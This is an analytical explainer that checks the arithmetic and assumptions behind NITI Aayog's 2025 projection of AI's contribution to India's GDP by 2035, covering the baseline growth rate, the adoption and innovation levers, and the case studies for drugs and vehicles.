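# NITI Aayog's 2025 projection of what AI could add to India's GDP by 2035

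## What does the report project, and from what baseline?

In September 2025 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published *AI for Viksit Bharat*, a report on what artificial intelligence (AI) could add to India's economy by 2035. The report projects that wider use of AI in existing industries could make India's gross domestic product (GDP) $500–600 billion larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. New products and industries that grow out of AI-assisted research could add a further $280–475 billion. "Viksit Bharat" ("developed India") is the government's name for its goal of making India a developed country by 2047.

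Both figures are additions to a forecast of how the economy would grow anyway. That forecast is on the low side, and it affects how large AI's contribution looks.

### Who produced it

The report was issued by the Frontier Tech Hub, the emerging-technologies unit of NITI Aayog, an advisory body that does not make binding policy. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and electronics and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw launched it on 15 September 2025, according to Governance Now's *NITI Aayog deploys AI to navigate the way to Viksit Bharat* (2025). NITI Aayog's vice chairperson Suman Bery, its chief executive B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, were also present. NITI Aayog calls the report a first version and says it will revise it from time to time.

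The consultancy McKinsey & Company provided the report's "analysis & insights", according to the acknowledgements. A ten-member expert council guided the work, including N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata group's holding company; Anish Shah, who runs Mahindra & Mahindra; Neelkanth Mishra, chief economist of Axis Bank; and Chandrajit Banerjee, head of the Confederation of Indian Industry. Two other members were McKinsey partners, Noshir Kaka and Anu Madgavkar, the latter from the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm. McKinsey also supplied several of the most important inputs. With two of the firm's partners as members, the council was not a fully independent check on the numbers, though that does not make them wrong.

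### The growth gap

GDP is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Nominal GDP values them at the prices of that year, so it rises when prices rise, even if output stands still. Real GDP holds prices fixed at those of a chosen base year, so it rises only when output does. The choice of base year can change the level a great deal. India's statisticians valued the output of 2024-25 at ₹188 trillion on their old base year, 2011-12, and at ₹300 trillion on the new one, 2022-23, as Informist's *New GDP series ups FY25 growth estimate to 7.1%, lowers for FY24* (2026) records. (India's fiscal year runs from April to March.)

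Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that already includes the growth of earlier years:

GDP in the final year = GDP in the first year × (1 + growth rate)^number of years

NITI Aayog starts from a GDP of $3.6 trillion in 2024. On the business-as-usual path, GDP grows 5.7% a year and reaches $6.6 trillion in 2035. At 8% a year it would reach $8.4 trillion, but NITI Aayog gives $8.3 trillion. Rounding probably explains the difference, since a starting value of $3.56 trillion would produce both published figures (author's arithmetic). The growth gap is the difference between the two paths in 2035, which NITI Aayog puts at $1.7 trillion.

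The growth gap measures how far the forecast falls short of an 8% target, so it doesn't estimate what AI will do. NITI Aayog calls the 8% rate "aspirational", and Governance Now reported that, at the launch, Subrahmanyam spoke of an 8% growth "ambition".

NITI Aayog groups AI's potential contribution into three "levers" and expresses each as a share of the gap. The adoption lever is the productivity gain from using AI in existing industries, and its dollar value comes from a McKinsey model of which work AI and robots could take over. The innovation lever covers new products and industries, and its value comes from revenue forecasts for fast-growing sectors. The technology-services lever concerns India's IT services exporters, and NITI Aayog leaves it to a separate publication.

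| Lever | Stated share of the gap | That share of $1.7 trillion (author's arithmetic) | Printed dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 30–35% | $510–595 billion | $500–600 billion |
| Innovation | at least 20–30% | $340–510 billion | at least $280–475 billion |
| Technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion | none |

The percentage share and the dollar figure agree for adoption but differ slightly for innovation, where $280–475 billion is 16–28% of $1.7 trillion, not the stated 20–30%. The words "at least" before a range also make it harder to know which end NITI Aayog means. For innovation, the dollar figure is still the better one to quote because NITI Aayog shows a calculation for it.

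The adoption and innovation levers total $780 billion to $1.075 trillion, or 46–63% of the gap (press headlines differed on which figure to use). Adding technology services brings the stated shares to 65–85%. So by NITI Aayog's own account, AI alone would not deliver 8% growth, and other sources would have to close the remaining 15–35% of the gap.

Adding the adoption and innovation levers to the business-as-usual path would raise average annual growth from 5.7% to between 6.7% and 7.1%. All three levers, each at the top of its range, would raise it to about 7.5% (author's arithmetic), which is about how fast India's economy is already growing.

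### Is 5.7% a fair baseline?

When the report came out, India's economy was growing faster than the 5.7% that NITI Aayog calls the country's "current growth rate". Official data at the time showed growth of 7.8% in April–June 2025. In July 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 6.4% for both 2025 and 2026, and in October it raised its forecast for the fiscal year 2025-26 to 6.6%, according to Outlook Business' *IMF Raises India's GDP Growth Forecast to 6.6% for FY26*. The World Bank expected 6.5%.

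The statistics ministry, MoSPI, has since revised the GDP series, moving the base year to 2022-23 on 27 February 2026 (*Press Note on New Series of Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Estimates*, 2026). Informist reported that the change raised growth in 2024-25 from 6.5% to 7.1% and cut growth in 2023-24 from 9.2% to 7.2%. The ministry estimated growth of 7.6% for 2025-26, and the government's press office, PIB, repeated that figure in *Redefining Growth* (2026). ThePrint reported that growth in April–June 2025 fell to 6.7% in the new series, from the 7.8% that was public when NITI Aayog launched its report.

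In August 2026 MoSPI (2026) again revised the figures from 2022-23 onwards, using new indices of producer prices and industrial output. Its estimate of growth for July–September 2025 was 8.2% in the old series and 8.4% in the February series, and is now 8.1%.

India's growth has stayed high. Real GDP rose 7.8% year on year in April–June 2026 and 7.9% in July–September (Xinhua, *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27*, 2026). In October, the IMF raised its growth forecasts to 7.0% for both 2026-27 and 2027-28 (The New Indian Express, *India’s growth outlook strengthens as IMF projects 7% expansion for two years*, 2026). A week earlier, India's central bank, the RBI, had revised its 2026-27 forecast to 7.1% (The Pioneer, *IMF raises India’s FY27 growth forecast to 7%*, 2026). The RBI raised that forecast to 7.5% on 4 December (IANS, *RBI raises GDP growth forecast to 7.5 pc for FY27*, 2026).

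Hindustan Times' *India weathered global storm better than its peers, says IMF* (2026) mentions a controversy over the statistical integrity of the April–June 2026 figures and says the IMF's assessment should settle it. The data would have to be seriously wrong for 5.7% to describe current growth, because the lowest annual figure in either series for the three fiscal years from 2023-24 to 2025-26 is 6.5%, from the old series for 2024-25.

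A better defence of the 5.7% figure is that it is an average over eleven years, which can be well below today's rate because economies tend to slow as they grow richer. In the method chapter, NITI Aayog treats business-as-usual growth as a projection for 2024–2035, built up sector by sector from the database of IHS, a commercial data provider. If India grows 7.6% in 2025-26, 7.5% in 2026-27 and 7.0% in 2027-28, in line with the ministry's February estimate and the RBI and IMF forecasts, growth in the remaining eight years would have to average about 5.1% for the eleven-year average to be 5.7% (author's arithmetic). Such a marked slowdown is possible, but NITI Aayog gives no reason to expect one.

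The choice of baseline matters because small differences in growth rates compound over time. The table changes only the baseline, keeping the starting point at $3.6 trillion and the target at 8% (author's arithmetic).

| Baseline growth | GDP in 2035 | Gap to the 8% path ($8.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | $6.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion (NITI Aayog prints $1.7 trillion) |
| 6.5% | $7.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
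| 7.0% | $7.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 7.5% | $8.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

If India would grow at 6.5% rather than 5.7% without a special push on AI, the gap shrinks by about a third. The IMF and the World Bank were forecasting growth close to 6.5% in the autumn of 2025. The higher baseline also adds nearly $600 billion to GDP in 2035, about as much as the whole adoption lever.

A higher baseline increases the share of the gap that AI would fill, but does not make AI's contribution smaller in dollars. The same $780 billion–$1.075 trillion would fill 65–90% of a $1.2 trillion gap, and could fill all of the $0.8 trillion gap at 7% growth. The report's percentages therefore depend as much on the baseline as on AI, so the dollar figures are the ones to judge.

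### Constant or current dollars?

NITI Aayog states no price year for its 2035 figures, but they appear to be in constant dollars, at roughly 2024 prices. The adoption calculation begins with "real GDP" for 2022. The growth rates also look like real ones, because nominal growth in India runs well above 5.7%. PIB puts nominal growth at 8.6% for 2025-26, and Xinhua reports 12.5% for July–September 2026, when real growth was 7.9%.

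The starting value, by contrast, looks like nominal GDP converted into dollars. Business Today's *India's FY26 real GDP seen at ₹322.58 lakh crore* (2026) gives nominal GDP for 2024-25 as ₹318 trillion, or $3.6 trillion at about 88 rupees to the dollar. If a starting value in current prices grows at real rates, the result is in the starting year's prices.

This inference could be wrong, because nominal GDP in dollars also depends on the exchange rate. If the rupee lost several per cent a year against the dollar, nominal dollar growth of 5.7% would be quite ordinary. The difference matters because if the $600 billion at the top of the adoption lever were in 2035 dollars, and dollar prices rose 2% a year, it would buy what about $480 billion bought in 2024 (author's arithmetic). For the same reason, comparing the $6.6 trillion or the $8.3 trillion with a forecast of India's GDP in current dollars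 could be misleading without adjusting one of them.

### India's share of global AI value

NITI Aayog writes at the start of the report that AI adoption "is expected to add $17–26T to the global economy" over the next decade, and that India could capture 10–15% of that value. India's share would then be between $1.7 trillion (10% of $17 trillion) and $3.9 trillion (15% of $26 trillion). The lower figure equals the whole growth gap, and the higher figure is more than twice the gap. NITI Aayog calculates the value of the levers separately, and their total is much smaller.

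NITI Aayog's footnote leads to McKinsey's June 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*. McKinsey estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could be worth $6.1–7.9 trillion "annually", and that other forms of AI and analytics could unlock $11–17.7 trillion. The sum is $17.1–25.6 trillion, which rounds to NITI Aayog's range. This is a yearly potential, not a ten-year total. O'Sullivan's (2023) press report, *AI’s Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*, also gave the whole range as an annual figure. A later McKinsey estimate, summarised by Marketing AI Institute, is $15.5–22.9 trillion a year by 2040.

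McKinsey's figure describes what the technology could yield each year in wide use, and McKinsey did not forecast that the world would reach it by 2035. Its scenarios for how fast that might happen have half of today's work activities automated at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. NITI Aayog presents this yearly potential, which had no firm date, as an expected gain over ten years.

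The global figure does not fit the rest of the report, whether it is a yearly amount or a ten-year total. GDP is a yearly quantity, so the levers' contributions are yearly amounts too. If the global figure is yearly, India's share of it, $1.7–3.9 trillion, exceeds the three levers combined, which reach about $1.4 trillion at most. If it is a ten-year total and the yearly gain rises by the same amount each year, India's gain in the tenth year would be only $0.3–0.7 trillion, less than the adoption and innovation levers together (author's arithmetic). The calculations for those two levers do not use the global figure, so the mistake does not affect them.

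The 10–15% share is itself hard to support. In 2023 the education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Economic Forecast*, put $2.6–4.4 trillion at roughly 2–4% of world GDP, which implies a world economy of somewhat over $100 trillion. India's $3.6 trillion is about 3% of that, so NITI Aayog is suggesting that India could capture a share three to five times as large as its share of the world economy. It cites a large workforce trained in science and engineering, expanding research, and growing digital capability, but does not show how these lead to 10–15%. McKinsey's own modelling is evidence against so large a share, since it projects that automation will arrive more slowly in India than in richer countries because low wages reduce the savings from replacing labour with software.

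## How does the report get $500–600 billion from AI adoption?

NITI Aayog estimates how much work AI could take over by 2035 and assumes that the displaced workers stay in the same sector and produce something else. The $500–600 billion is their additional output.

NITI Aayog's glossary defines AI broadly, including machine learning, data analytics and "hardware-driven automation, such as robotics". The total therefore covers welding robots in car factories as well as chatbots in banks.

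### The calculation, step by step

NITI Aayog started with each of 16 sectors' employment and real GDP in 2022, which it took from the IHS database. It divided GDP by employment to get productivity, or output per worker.

The next input is the adoption rate, the share of a sector's work that AI and robots are likely to have taken over by 2035. The rate comes from a McKinsey Global Institute model covering about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. McKinsey has published scenarios of this kind since 2017. They depend on when technology will be able to do an activity, how long it takes to build a working product, whether that product costs less than human labour, and how quickly new technology spreads. Adoption rates vary between countries because wages and the mix of occupations do.

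NITI Aayog tests whether technology can match or exceed the top quarter of human workers at a given task. That is a demanding standard, because a firm might automate a task with a system that is only adequate but much cheaper.

The model has three timings for each sector (early, midpoint and late), which NITI Aayog uses to build two scenarios. In the moderate scenario, sectors start later and adopt AI more slowly. In the accelerated scenario, they move to an earlier timing by 2035, for example from late to midpoint. The $500–600 billion comes from the accelerated scenario, and the chapter's text gives no total for the moderate one. The figure is therefore an estimate of what fast adoption could add, not the expected outcome.

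The report then treats the adoption rate as extra labour. Take a sector with 100 workers who each produce $10,000 a year, or $1 million in total. If AI takes over 10% of the work, it does the work of 10 people. If those 10 people find other work in the sector and are as productive as before, the sector produces as much as 110 workers would have, or $1.1 million. Over the 13 years from 2022 to 2035, that is about 0.74% of extra growth a year. NITI Aayog also allows for redeployed workers to be up to 20% less productive. At 20% less, output would be $1.08 million and extra growth about 0.59% a year (author's arithmetic).

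In this calculation, the whole gain comes from the redeployed workers. If they found no other work, 90 people and some machines would produce the same $1 million as before, and AI would add nothing to GDP.

Finally, NITI Aayog adds the extra growth rate to each sector's business-as-usual growth and applies the sum to 2024 GDP. AI's contribution is the difference between the resulting 2035 GDP and the business-as-usual figure for that year. The extra growth rate covers 13 years but is applied to only 11, which leaves out two years of gains and makes the result somewhat lower.

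The same step may also count some growth twice. Any forecast based on normal growth already includes some automation, because firms have been buying robots and analytics software for years. Adding the full effect of automation would count that part again. NITI Aayog describes no adjustment for this, and its broad definition of AI makes the overlap larger. It has since edited other parts of the online text, but not the adoption chapter's method or figures.

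### Working the sum backwards

The chapter's text does not give the adoption rates, but they can be estimated from the result by treating the economy as a single sector (author's arithmetic throughout).

An extra $500–600 billion would make 2035 GDP 7.5–9% larger than on the business-as-usual path. AI would have to raise average annual growth from 2024 by 0.7–0.8 percentage points, from 5.7% to 6.4–6.5%. Over 13 years, that is equivalent to adding 9.5–11.5% to the workforce. If every displaced worker is redeployed at full productivity, AI and robots must therefore take over roughly a tenth of all work by 2035. If redeployed workers are 20% less productive, the share rises to 12–14%.

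These rates are averages weighted by output, so a sector that produces a lot with few workers, such as finance, counts for more than it would if the averages were weighted by number of workers.

In 2023, McKinsey estimated that automation could add 0.5–3.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth up to 2040. The adoption lever is near the bottom of that range. In McKinsey's midpoint scenario, a quarter to a third of work activities worldwide could change within a decade. A lower figure makes sense for India because its wages are low.

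The 20% allowance may also explain why the result is a range. An adoption rate of 11.5% gives $600 billion with full redeployment and about $480 billion, close to the published $500 billion, if redeployed workers are 20% less productive. This is a guess, and it can't be the whole explanation because the ranges for individual sectors are too narrow.

### The banking and manufacturing figures

NITI Aayog gives separate figures of $50–55 billion for financial services and $85–100 billion for manufacturing. In banking, it expects AI to automate compliance checks, detect fraud, help decide who gets a loan and give customers personal advice. In factories, AI would predict when machines need maintenance, check quality and help design products. Some of these uses would raise output or quality without freeing workers, so a method based on redeployed labour may not capture them.

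The two sectors account for about a quarter of the projected gain from AI adoption. The rest has to come from the other 14 sectors, for which the chapter's text gives no dollar amounts.

NITI Aayog also writes that AI could account for as much as 20–25% of each of these two sectors' GDP by 2035, which is hard to reconcile with the dollar figures. The table shows how large each sector would be in 2035 if its dollar figure were 20–25% of its GDP (author's arithmetic).

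| Sector | AI's contribution | Implied size of the sector | Implied share of $6.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | $50–55 billion | $200–275 billion | 3–4% |
| Manufacturing | $85–100 billion | $340–500 billion | 5–8% |

If AI's $135–155 billion were 20–25% of output in manufacturing and financial services, the two sectors would together make up 8–12% of 2035 GDP. But elsewhere NITI Aayog puts manufacturing, financial services, pharmaceuticals and automotive at roughly 25% of 2035 GDP, or about $1.65 trillion. Drug and car makers are normally counted as part of manufacturing. If they are here too, AI's share of the two sectors' output is only 8–9%. For the share to be 20–25%, pharmaceuticals and automotive would have to be counted separately and make up 13–17% of GDP on their own, which is not plausible.

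The 20–25% may refer to growth in the two sectors' output. If the sectors grow as fast as the whole economy, their output will rise by about $750 billion between 2024 and 2035 without AI, and $135–155 billion is 18–21% of that increase (author's arithmetic). The percentage might also include gains from the innovation lever. Neither reading matches the printed sentence, so the dollar figures are safer to quote.

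The dollar figures also cast doubt on the claim that these two sectors are among those AI will affect most, because a gain of 8–9% is about the same as the 7.5–9% for the whole economy.

### Will displaced workers find equally productive work?

The redeployment assumption comes from McKinsey's own work. McKinsey's estimate of global productivity growth assumes that affected workers move to activities in which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022. *Agents, robots, and us*, a later McKinsey Global Institute study of the United States, places outside its scope the question of whether new demand and new industries will absorb displaced workers. So McKinsey's research estimates how much GDP would grow if redeployment worked, but it is not evidence that it will.

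Some historical evidence supports this. McKinsey Global Institute notes that demand for labour in the United States stayed strong through several waves of automation because new activities appeared faster than machines replaced old ones. This usually happens because automation lowers costs, so customers or owners have more money to spend on other things, which creates work. Similarly, workers in India went on strike over the introduction of computers, fearing that typists and filing clerks would lose their jobs, but the country later built a large software industry.

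NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), published a month after the projection, gives a less optimistic default outlook. It puts employment in technology services at 7.5–8 million in 2023. Without action, this would fall to 6 million by 2031, a loss of 20–25%. With the right policies, it could reach 10 million. Customer service, which employed 2–2.5 million people, could shrink to 1.8 million or grow to 3.1 million.

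In the scenario without action, the industry most exposed to AI loses workers, whereas the adoption lever assumes that each sector keeps them. Both could be partly true, because the projection's 16 sectors are broad and a programmer who leaves an IT company could find work elsewhere in the same sector. The number of workers involved is also small compared with India's labour force of more than 500 million. Even so, NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap makes redeployment depend on a national programme of training and education, while the projection assumes it.

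A job in the same sector is also not enough, because the new job has to be almost as productive as the old one. In India this is a serious difficulty. According to NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), about 490 million people, roughly 90% of the labour force, work informally, without written contracts, job security or social protection. They produce about $5 an hour, against an average of $11 for all workers. (These amounts are too high to be at market exchange rates and are probably adjusted for India's lower prices, but it is the ratio that matters here.)

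An average worker who moved into average informal work would therefore become about 55% less productive, far more than the 20% the projection allows. The loss could be greater for someone leaving a formal job, because if 90% of workers produce $5 an hour and the overall average is $11, the remaining 10% must produce about $65 an hour on average (author's arithmetic).

This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because nearly half of informal workers are in agriculture, where productivity is low, and a bank clerk who stays in finance will not become a farm labourer. But workers who lose their jobs sometimes change sectors, and NITI Aayog mentions "absorption into other growth sectors" near the end of the report as one way to keep them employed.

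The next table (author's arithmetic) shows how the estimate changes with what happens to the displaced workers. It holds everything else fixed, including the adoption rate at 10.5%, which gives the middle of the published range.

| What happens to displaced workers | Extra GDP in 2035 |
|---|---|
| All find work and are as productive as before | $550 billion |
| All find work but are 20% less productive | $440 billion |
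| Half find equally productive work and half find none | $280 billion |
| All find work but are 55% less productive | $250 billion |
| None find work | $0 |

Informal work could become more productive in the meantime. NITI Aayog aims for informal workers to produce $15 an hour by 2035, three times as much as now. Hourly output would have to grow about 11.6% a year for ten years to reach that target (author's arithmetic). Suryamurthy, in *NITI Aayog’s Roadmap Aims to Formalize India’s 490 Million Informal Workers*, saw steep structural hurdles to that plan.

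Redeployed workers also need equipment to work with and customers to buy what they make. The calculation assumes both, because it gives each redeployed worker the same output as an existing worker, or at most 20% less. In the manufacturing section, NITI Aayog acknowledges that "productivity gains alone will not deliver impact" unless industrial policy, trade policy and demand develop alongside them. It adds at the end that India will need stronger demand at home and a larger role in global supply chains. However, the method does not estimate demand, so the $500–600 billion is better understood as what India could produce than as what it would sell.

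### Will Indian firms adopt AI fast enough?

NITI Aayog concedes that India "has historically seen slow AI adoption" but expects better digital infrastructure and more mature technology to speed it up. It also lists risks that could slow progress. Most banks still run on old core systems, and connecting AI to them can delay the benefits by years. Many industrial parks lack the local computing power and fast networks that AI on the factory floor needs, and small manufacturers often cannot afford shared facilities or do not know about them.

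Technology services give an early indication of the gains. For the jobs roadmap, the consultancy BCG drew on more than 35 pilot projects with clients, and NITI Aayog reports that AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall. The gain could reach 50–60% for simple applications but was likely to stay below 10% for running infrastructure and networks. The adoption lever depends on AI taking over roughly a tenth of the work across the whole economy, so by 2035 other sectors would have to roughly match the gains software developers were already getting in pilots in 2025. Ten years is a long time to catch up, but pilots tend to be run where a technology works best.

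Much of the economy will also be harder to automate than software. NITI Aayog estimates that informal work produces about 45% of GDP, much of it in farming and construction. McKinsey found that generative AI affects physical work far less than office work, and low wages give employers less reason to buy robots. If informal businesses automated nothing, the formal economy would have to automate 17–21% of its work to reach the same total (author's arithmetic). That would be fast for India, though still below McKinsey's global midpoint.

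On the other hand, the model's assumptions about technology may already be too low. NITI Aayog does not give the model's date, but the calculation uses 2022 as its base year and cites McKinsey's 2023 research. McKinsey has revised such assumptions sharply before. In 2017 it estimated that software might understand language as well as a typical person by 2027 at the earliest, and in 2023 it judged that this had already happened. The same revision moved the midpoint estimate for when half of all work activities would be automated from about 2053 to 2045. AI has kept advancing quickly since.

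But better technology takes time to spread. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of working hours in the United States (44% with software and 13% with robots), but adds that adoption may take decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Cloud computing had been widely available since the mid-2000s, yet only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud in 2023. An adoption rate of around 10% by 2035 is far below what is technically possible, and could prove too low if AI tools become cheap enough to compete with Indian wages.

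Faster adoption would also mean more displaced workers. If AI took over 20% of work by 2035, the gain would be about $1 trillion with full redeployment. If the displaced workers became 55% less productive, it would be about $480 billion, slightly below the published range despite almost twice as much automation (author's arithmetic).

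## How does the report get $280–475 billion from new industries?

For the innovation lever, NITI Aayog projected the revenue of 18 fast-growing industries to 2035, converted the increase into GDP and attributed part of it to AI.

This lever relies on AI making research cheaper. A new drug costs $1–2 billion to develop and an all-new electric vehicle platform $1–1.5 billion, and NITI Aayog argues that costs this high have held India back. If AI lowers them, more Indian firms could afford to compete.

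### The 18 industries

McKinsey calls an industry an "arena" if it grows fast and its market shares shift a great deal. McKinsey Global Institute's *The next big arenas of competition* listed 18 global arenas in October 2024. They include semiconductors, robotics, video games and obesity drugs, according to McKinsey's *India should get ready to shine in future arenas of business growth*. NITI Aayog kept 11 of the 18 and added seven that are particularly relevant to India.

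NITI Aayog cites McKinsey's June 2025 study *India's future arenas* for 2023 revenue. That study also has 18 industries, but divides them into nine global and nine national ones. The two Indian lists differ slightly. For example, software-assisted vehicles are only on NITI Aayog's.

NITI Aayog considers AI the main driver of growth in ten arenas:

- AI software and services
- cloud services
- cybersecurity
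- semiconductors and circuit boards
- software-assisted vehicles
- car components
- medical devices
- biopharmaceuticals
- space technology
- aerospace and defence

### From revenue to GDP

The last column of the table shows the ratios that the published figures imply (author's arithmetic).

| Step | Amount | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the 18 arenas in 2023 | $640–750 billion | |
| Revenue in 2030 | $1.7–2.0 trillion | growth of 15% a year |
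| Revenue in 2035 | $3.6–4.5 trillion | growth of 16–18% a year from 2030 |
| Increase in GDP by 2035, all 18 arenas | $1.4–1.9 trillion | 47–51% of the increase in revenue |
| Increase in GDP, ten AI-led arenas | $380–660 billion | 27–35% of the increase for all 18 |
| Part credited to AI | $280–475 billion | 72–74% of the increase for the ten |

Revenue would have to grow by 15–16% a year for twelve years. NITI Aayog bases its 2030 figures on industry estimates and conversations with experts, then extends the trend to 2035. But the projected growth speeds up after 2030. At a steady 15%, revenue would reach only $3.4–4.0 trillion by 2035 (author's arithmetic). NITI Aayog probably extended each arena's trend separately, so the fastest-growing industries make up more of the total each year. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that growth in those industries won't slow as they get larger.

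Past arenas grew more slowly. McKinsey Global Institute found that the revenue of the 12 industries it classed as arenas for 2005–2020 rose 10% a year, against 4% for other industries. It also chose those 12 knowing that they had succeeded, whereas some of India's 18 may fail. But India's economy grows faster than the world's, and McKinsey Global Institute's *The race takes off in the next big arenas of competition* found that the global arenas' revenue recently grew about ten times as fast as that of other industries over three years.

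Revenue has to be converted into GDP because it includes what a firm pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value the firm adds. If a company sells $100 of car parts and spends $60 on steel and electricity, it adds $40. NITI Aayog applied a separate conversion factor to each sector, but the report does not list them. Without them, the average of about one half is hard to check, because a software company usually adds much more value per dollar of revenue than a factory that assembles imported parts.

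NITI Aayog does not explain why it credits AI with nearly three quarters of the ten arenas' growth. The claim is most plausible for semiconductors, cloud services and AI software, which McKinsey Global Institute calls the "AI foundation" industries. Their worldwide revenue has grown by $500 billion since 2022.

It is harder to attribute growth in some of the other industries to AI. Singh reported in *18 growth arenas McKinsey says could fuel India's global rise by 2040* that India's trade in car components moved from a $2.5 billion deficit in 2019 to a $300 million surplus in 2024 because of electrification and better quality. The medical device industry was already growing 12–15% a year. Even in semiconductors, India's push into manufacturing depends on a $10 billion package of government incentives.

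Sales of AI itself can explain only a small part of the total. Singh cites a forecast of $14 billion in Indian revenue from generative and agentic AI by 2030 (agentic AI carries out tasks with little supervision). That forecast may be too low. The industry association Nasscom estimated in June 2026 that Indian technology companies were already earning $10–12 billion a year from AI services, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). But even if revenue reached several times $14 billion, most of the $280–475 billion would still have to come from industries that use AI or supply its hardware.

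### Would much of this growth happen anyway?

The calculation for the innovation lever starts with the whole increase in revenue since 2023. NITI Aayog presents the lever as an addition to the business-as-usual path, but that path already includes some of the increase. Indian companies would sell more medical devices and car parts in 2035 than in 2023 even without a new push on AI. To isolate AI's contribution, NITI Aayog would need to take the difference between two forecasts for each arena, one with the push and one without, but it describes only one forecast.

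McKinsey expects the 18 arenas to supply about 30% of all India's GDP growth to 2040, which includes growth that would happen anyway. It does not suggest that their $1.4–1.9 trillion would come entirely on top of the baseline. If all of that amount did, it would fill 82–112% of the growth gap even without the adoption lever (author's arithmetic).

NITI Aayog's best defence is that the last step of its calculation credits AI with only part of the ten arenas' growth. This leaves out $100–185 billion, which could cover growth that needs no AI. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the arenas would have grown without AI. The next table (author's arithmetic) subtracts ordinary growth from the $380–660 billion at three different rates, assuming that revenue in the ten arenas grows as fast as in all 18.

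| Ordinary growth in the ten arenas | Increase in GDP left over |
|---|---|
| 5.7% a year, as in the baseline for the whole economy | $300–535 billion |
| 10% a year, as in the global arenas of 2005–2020 | $205–380 billion |
| 12% a year, McKinsey's threshold for a fast-growing Indian market | $140–280 billion |

The published $280–475 billion is reasonable if these industries would have grown by 5.7% a year without AI. But McKinsey looked for markets that were already growing by more than 12% a year. If they simply continued at 12%, then even if AI caused all the growth beyond that, it would add about half the published range or a little more. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because few industries keep growing at 12% for twelve years.

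New products also take sales from old ones. McKinsey notes that an arena can win part of an existing market with a better product. When someone buys a software-assisted car instead of an ordinary one, GDP rises only by the extra value of the new car. NITI Aayog mentions no deduction for lost sales elsewhere, or for the workers and investment that growing industries would draw from others.

Some of this gain may also be counted in the adoption lever. Suppose a bank pays $30 for an AI subscription that lets its staff produce $100 more. GDP rises by $100, of which $70 is the bank's and $30 is the software company's (ignoring the software company's own costs). The adoption lever counts the redeployed workers' full output without subtracting the cost of the AI, so it already includes the $100. If the innovation lever adds the software company's $30, that $30 is counted twice. The same could happen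 with AI in drug and car factories, which the adoption lever covers under manufacturing. NITI Aayog does not explain how it separated the two levers.

Inflation is another possible source of error. Industry revenue forecasts are usually in current dollars, but the baseline appears to be in constant dollars. If the arena forecasts include 2% inflation a year, the real increase is about a quarter smaller, and the lever's contribution falls to roughly $210–355 billion (author's arithmetic).

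These objections would all lower the figure, but NITI Aayog also gives a reason to raise it. The forecast covers only industries that people can already name, and AI may create an unforeseen "19th or 20th frontier". NITI Aayog points out that AI supercomputing capacity doubles every 8–10 months and the efficiency of AI algorithms every 15–18 months. This is a fair point, and it explains the "at least" before the range. The method also gives AI no credit in the other eight arenas, where it will surely help a little. But allowing for unknown industries doesn't correct an overestimate in the forecast for known ones.

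### The drug and car cases

NITI Aayog works out three examples in detail, and they are far smaller than the total.

The report suggests that India could license or launch 90–110 innovative medicines by 2034. Generics, which are copies of existing drugs, now make up 80% of the Indian market. AI could cut research costs by 20–30%, shorten drug discovery by 60–80%, and raise the success rate of clinical trials by 5–15%. Indian firms could sell the rights to a drug after finding a promising molecule or after the first or second phase of trials, or they could take the drug to market themselves.

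NITI Aayog values this opportunity at $5–8 billion, or about $55–75 million for each of the 90–110 medicines (author's arithmetic). But developing each one would still cost $0.7–1.6 billion after the saving from AI. The plan makes sense only if foreign partners pay for most of the late-stage development, or if the $5–8 billion is a yearly figure. NITI Aayog does not say which it is.

Software-assisted vehicles are cars, trucks and two-wheelers in which software controls many of the main functions and can be updated remotely. NITI Aayog expects them to make up 18–20 million of the 40–45 million vehicles in India's 2035 market. Its estimate includes what owners would pay in subscriptions.

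Engineers who design components currently simulate heat, stress or air resistance on computers, and each run can take hours or days. An AI model trained on such simulations can predict the result in milliseconds. Faster design could help India export more than its current $7–8 billion of parts a year and replace some of the $6–7 billion it imports.

| Case | Value in 2035 | Cumulative value by 2035 |
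|---|---|---|
| New drugs | $5–8 billion, if the figure is yearly | $5–8 billion, if it is cumulative |
| Software-assisted vehicles | $1.5–2 billion | $6–8 billion |
| Car-component design | $4–6 billion | $25–30 billion |

Only the yearly values can be compared with an addition to GDP in 2035. They total $10.5–16 billion at most, or 3–4% of the innovation lever, and about 2% without the drugs. If the three cases accounted for all the value in their arenas, the other seven arenas would have to add about $40–65 billion each (author's arithmetic). For comparison, the adoption lever gives $85–100 billion for all of manufacturing.

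The cases are examples, so their arenas could be worth much more. The vehicle case, for instance, leaves out the price of the vehicles, though including the full price would exaggerate the gain because most of them would replace vehicles Indians would have bought anyway. The examples give little support to a total of $280–475 billion, and NITI Aayog offers no similar calculation for the remaining arenas, such as chips, defence and cloud services.

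### The separate report on technology services

NITI Aayog published its study of the technology-services lever on 12 February 2026, according to IANS's *India’s technology services sector can scale to $750–850 billion by 2035*. The study, *India’s Technology Services* (2026), sets a target of raising the industry's annual revenue from about $265 billion to $750–850 billion by 2035. Its expert council included the heads of four IT companies, a senior Nasscom official and McKinsey's Noshir Kaka. Kaka also sat on the council for the GDP projection.

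The target is not a forecast. NITI Aayog derived it from the government's goals, by asking how large the industry must be to keep its revenue at 7–8% of GDP. What it actually expects is $500–580 billion:

- Existing business would add $150–180 billion, growing 4–5% a year.
- New business would add $100–120 billion. It includes AI agents that work alongside people, software products, data centres, and research for foreign companies.
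- A gap of $250–300 billion to the target would remain.
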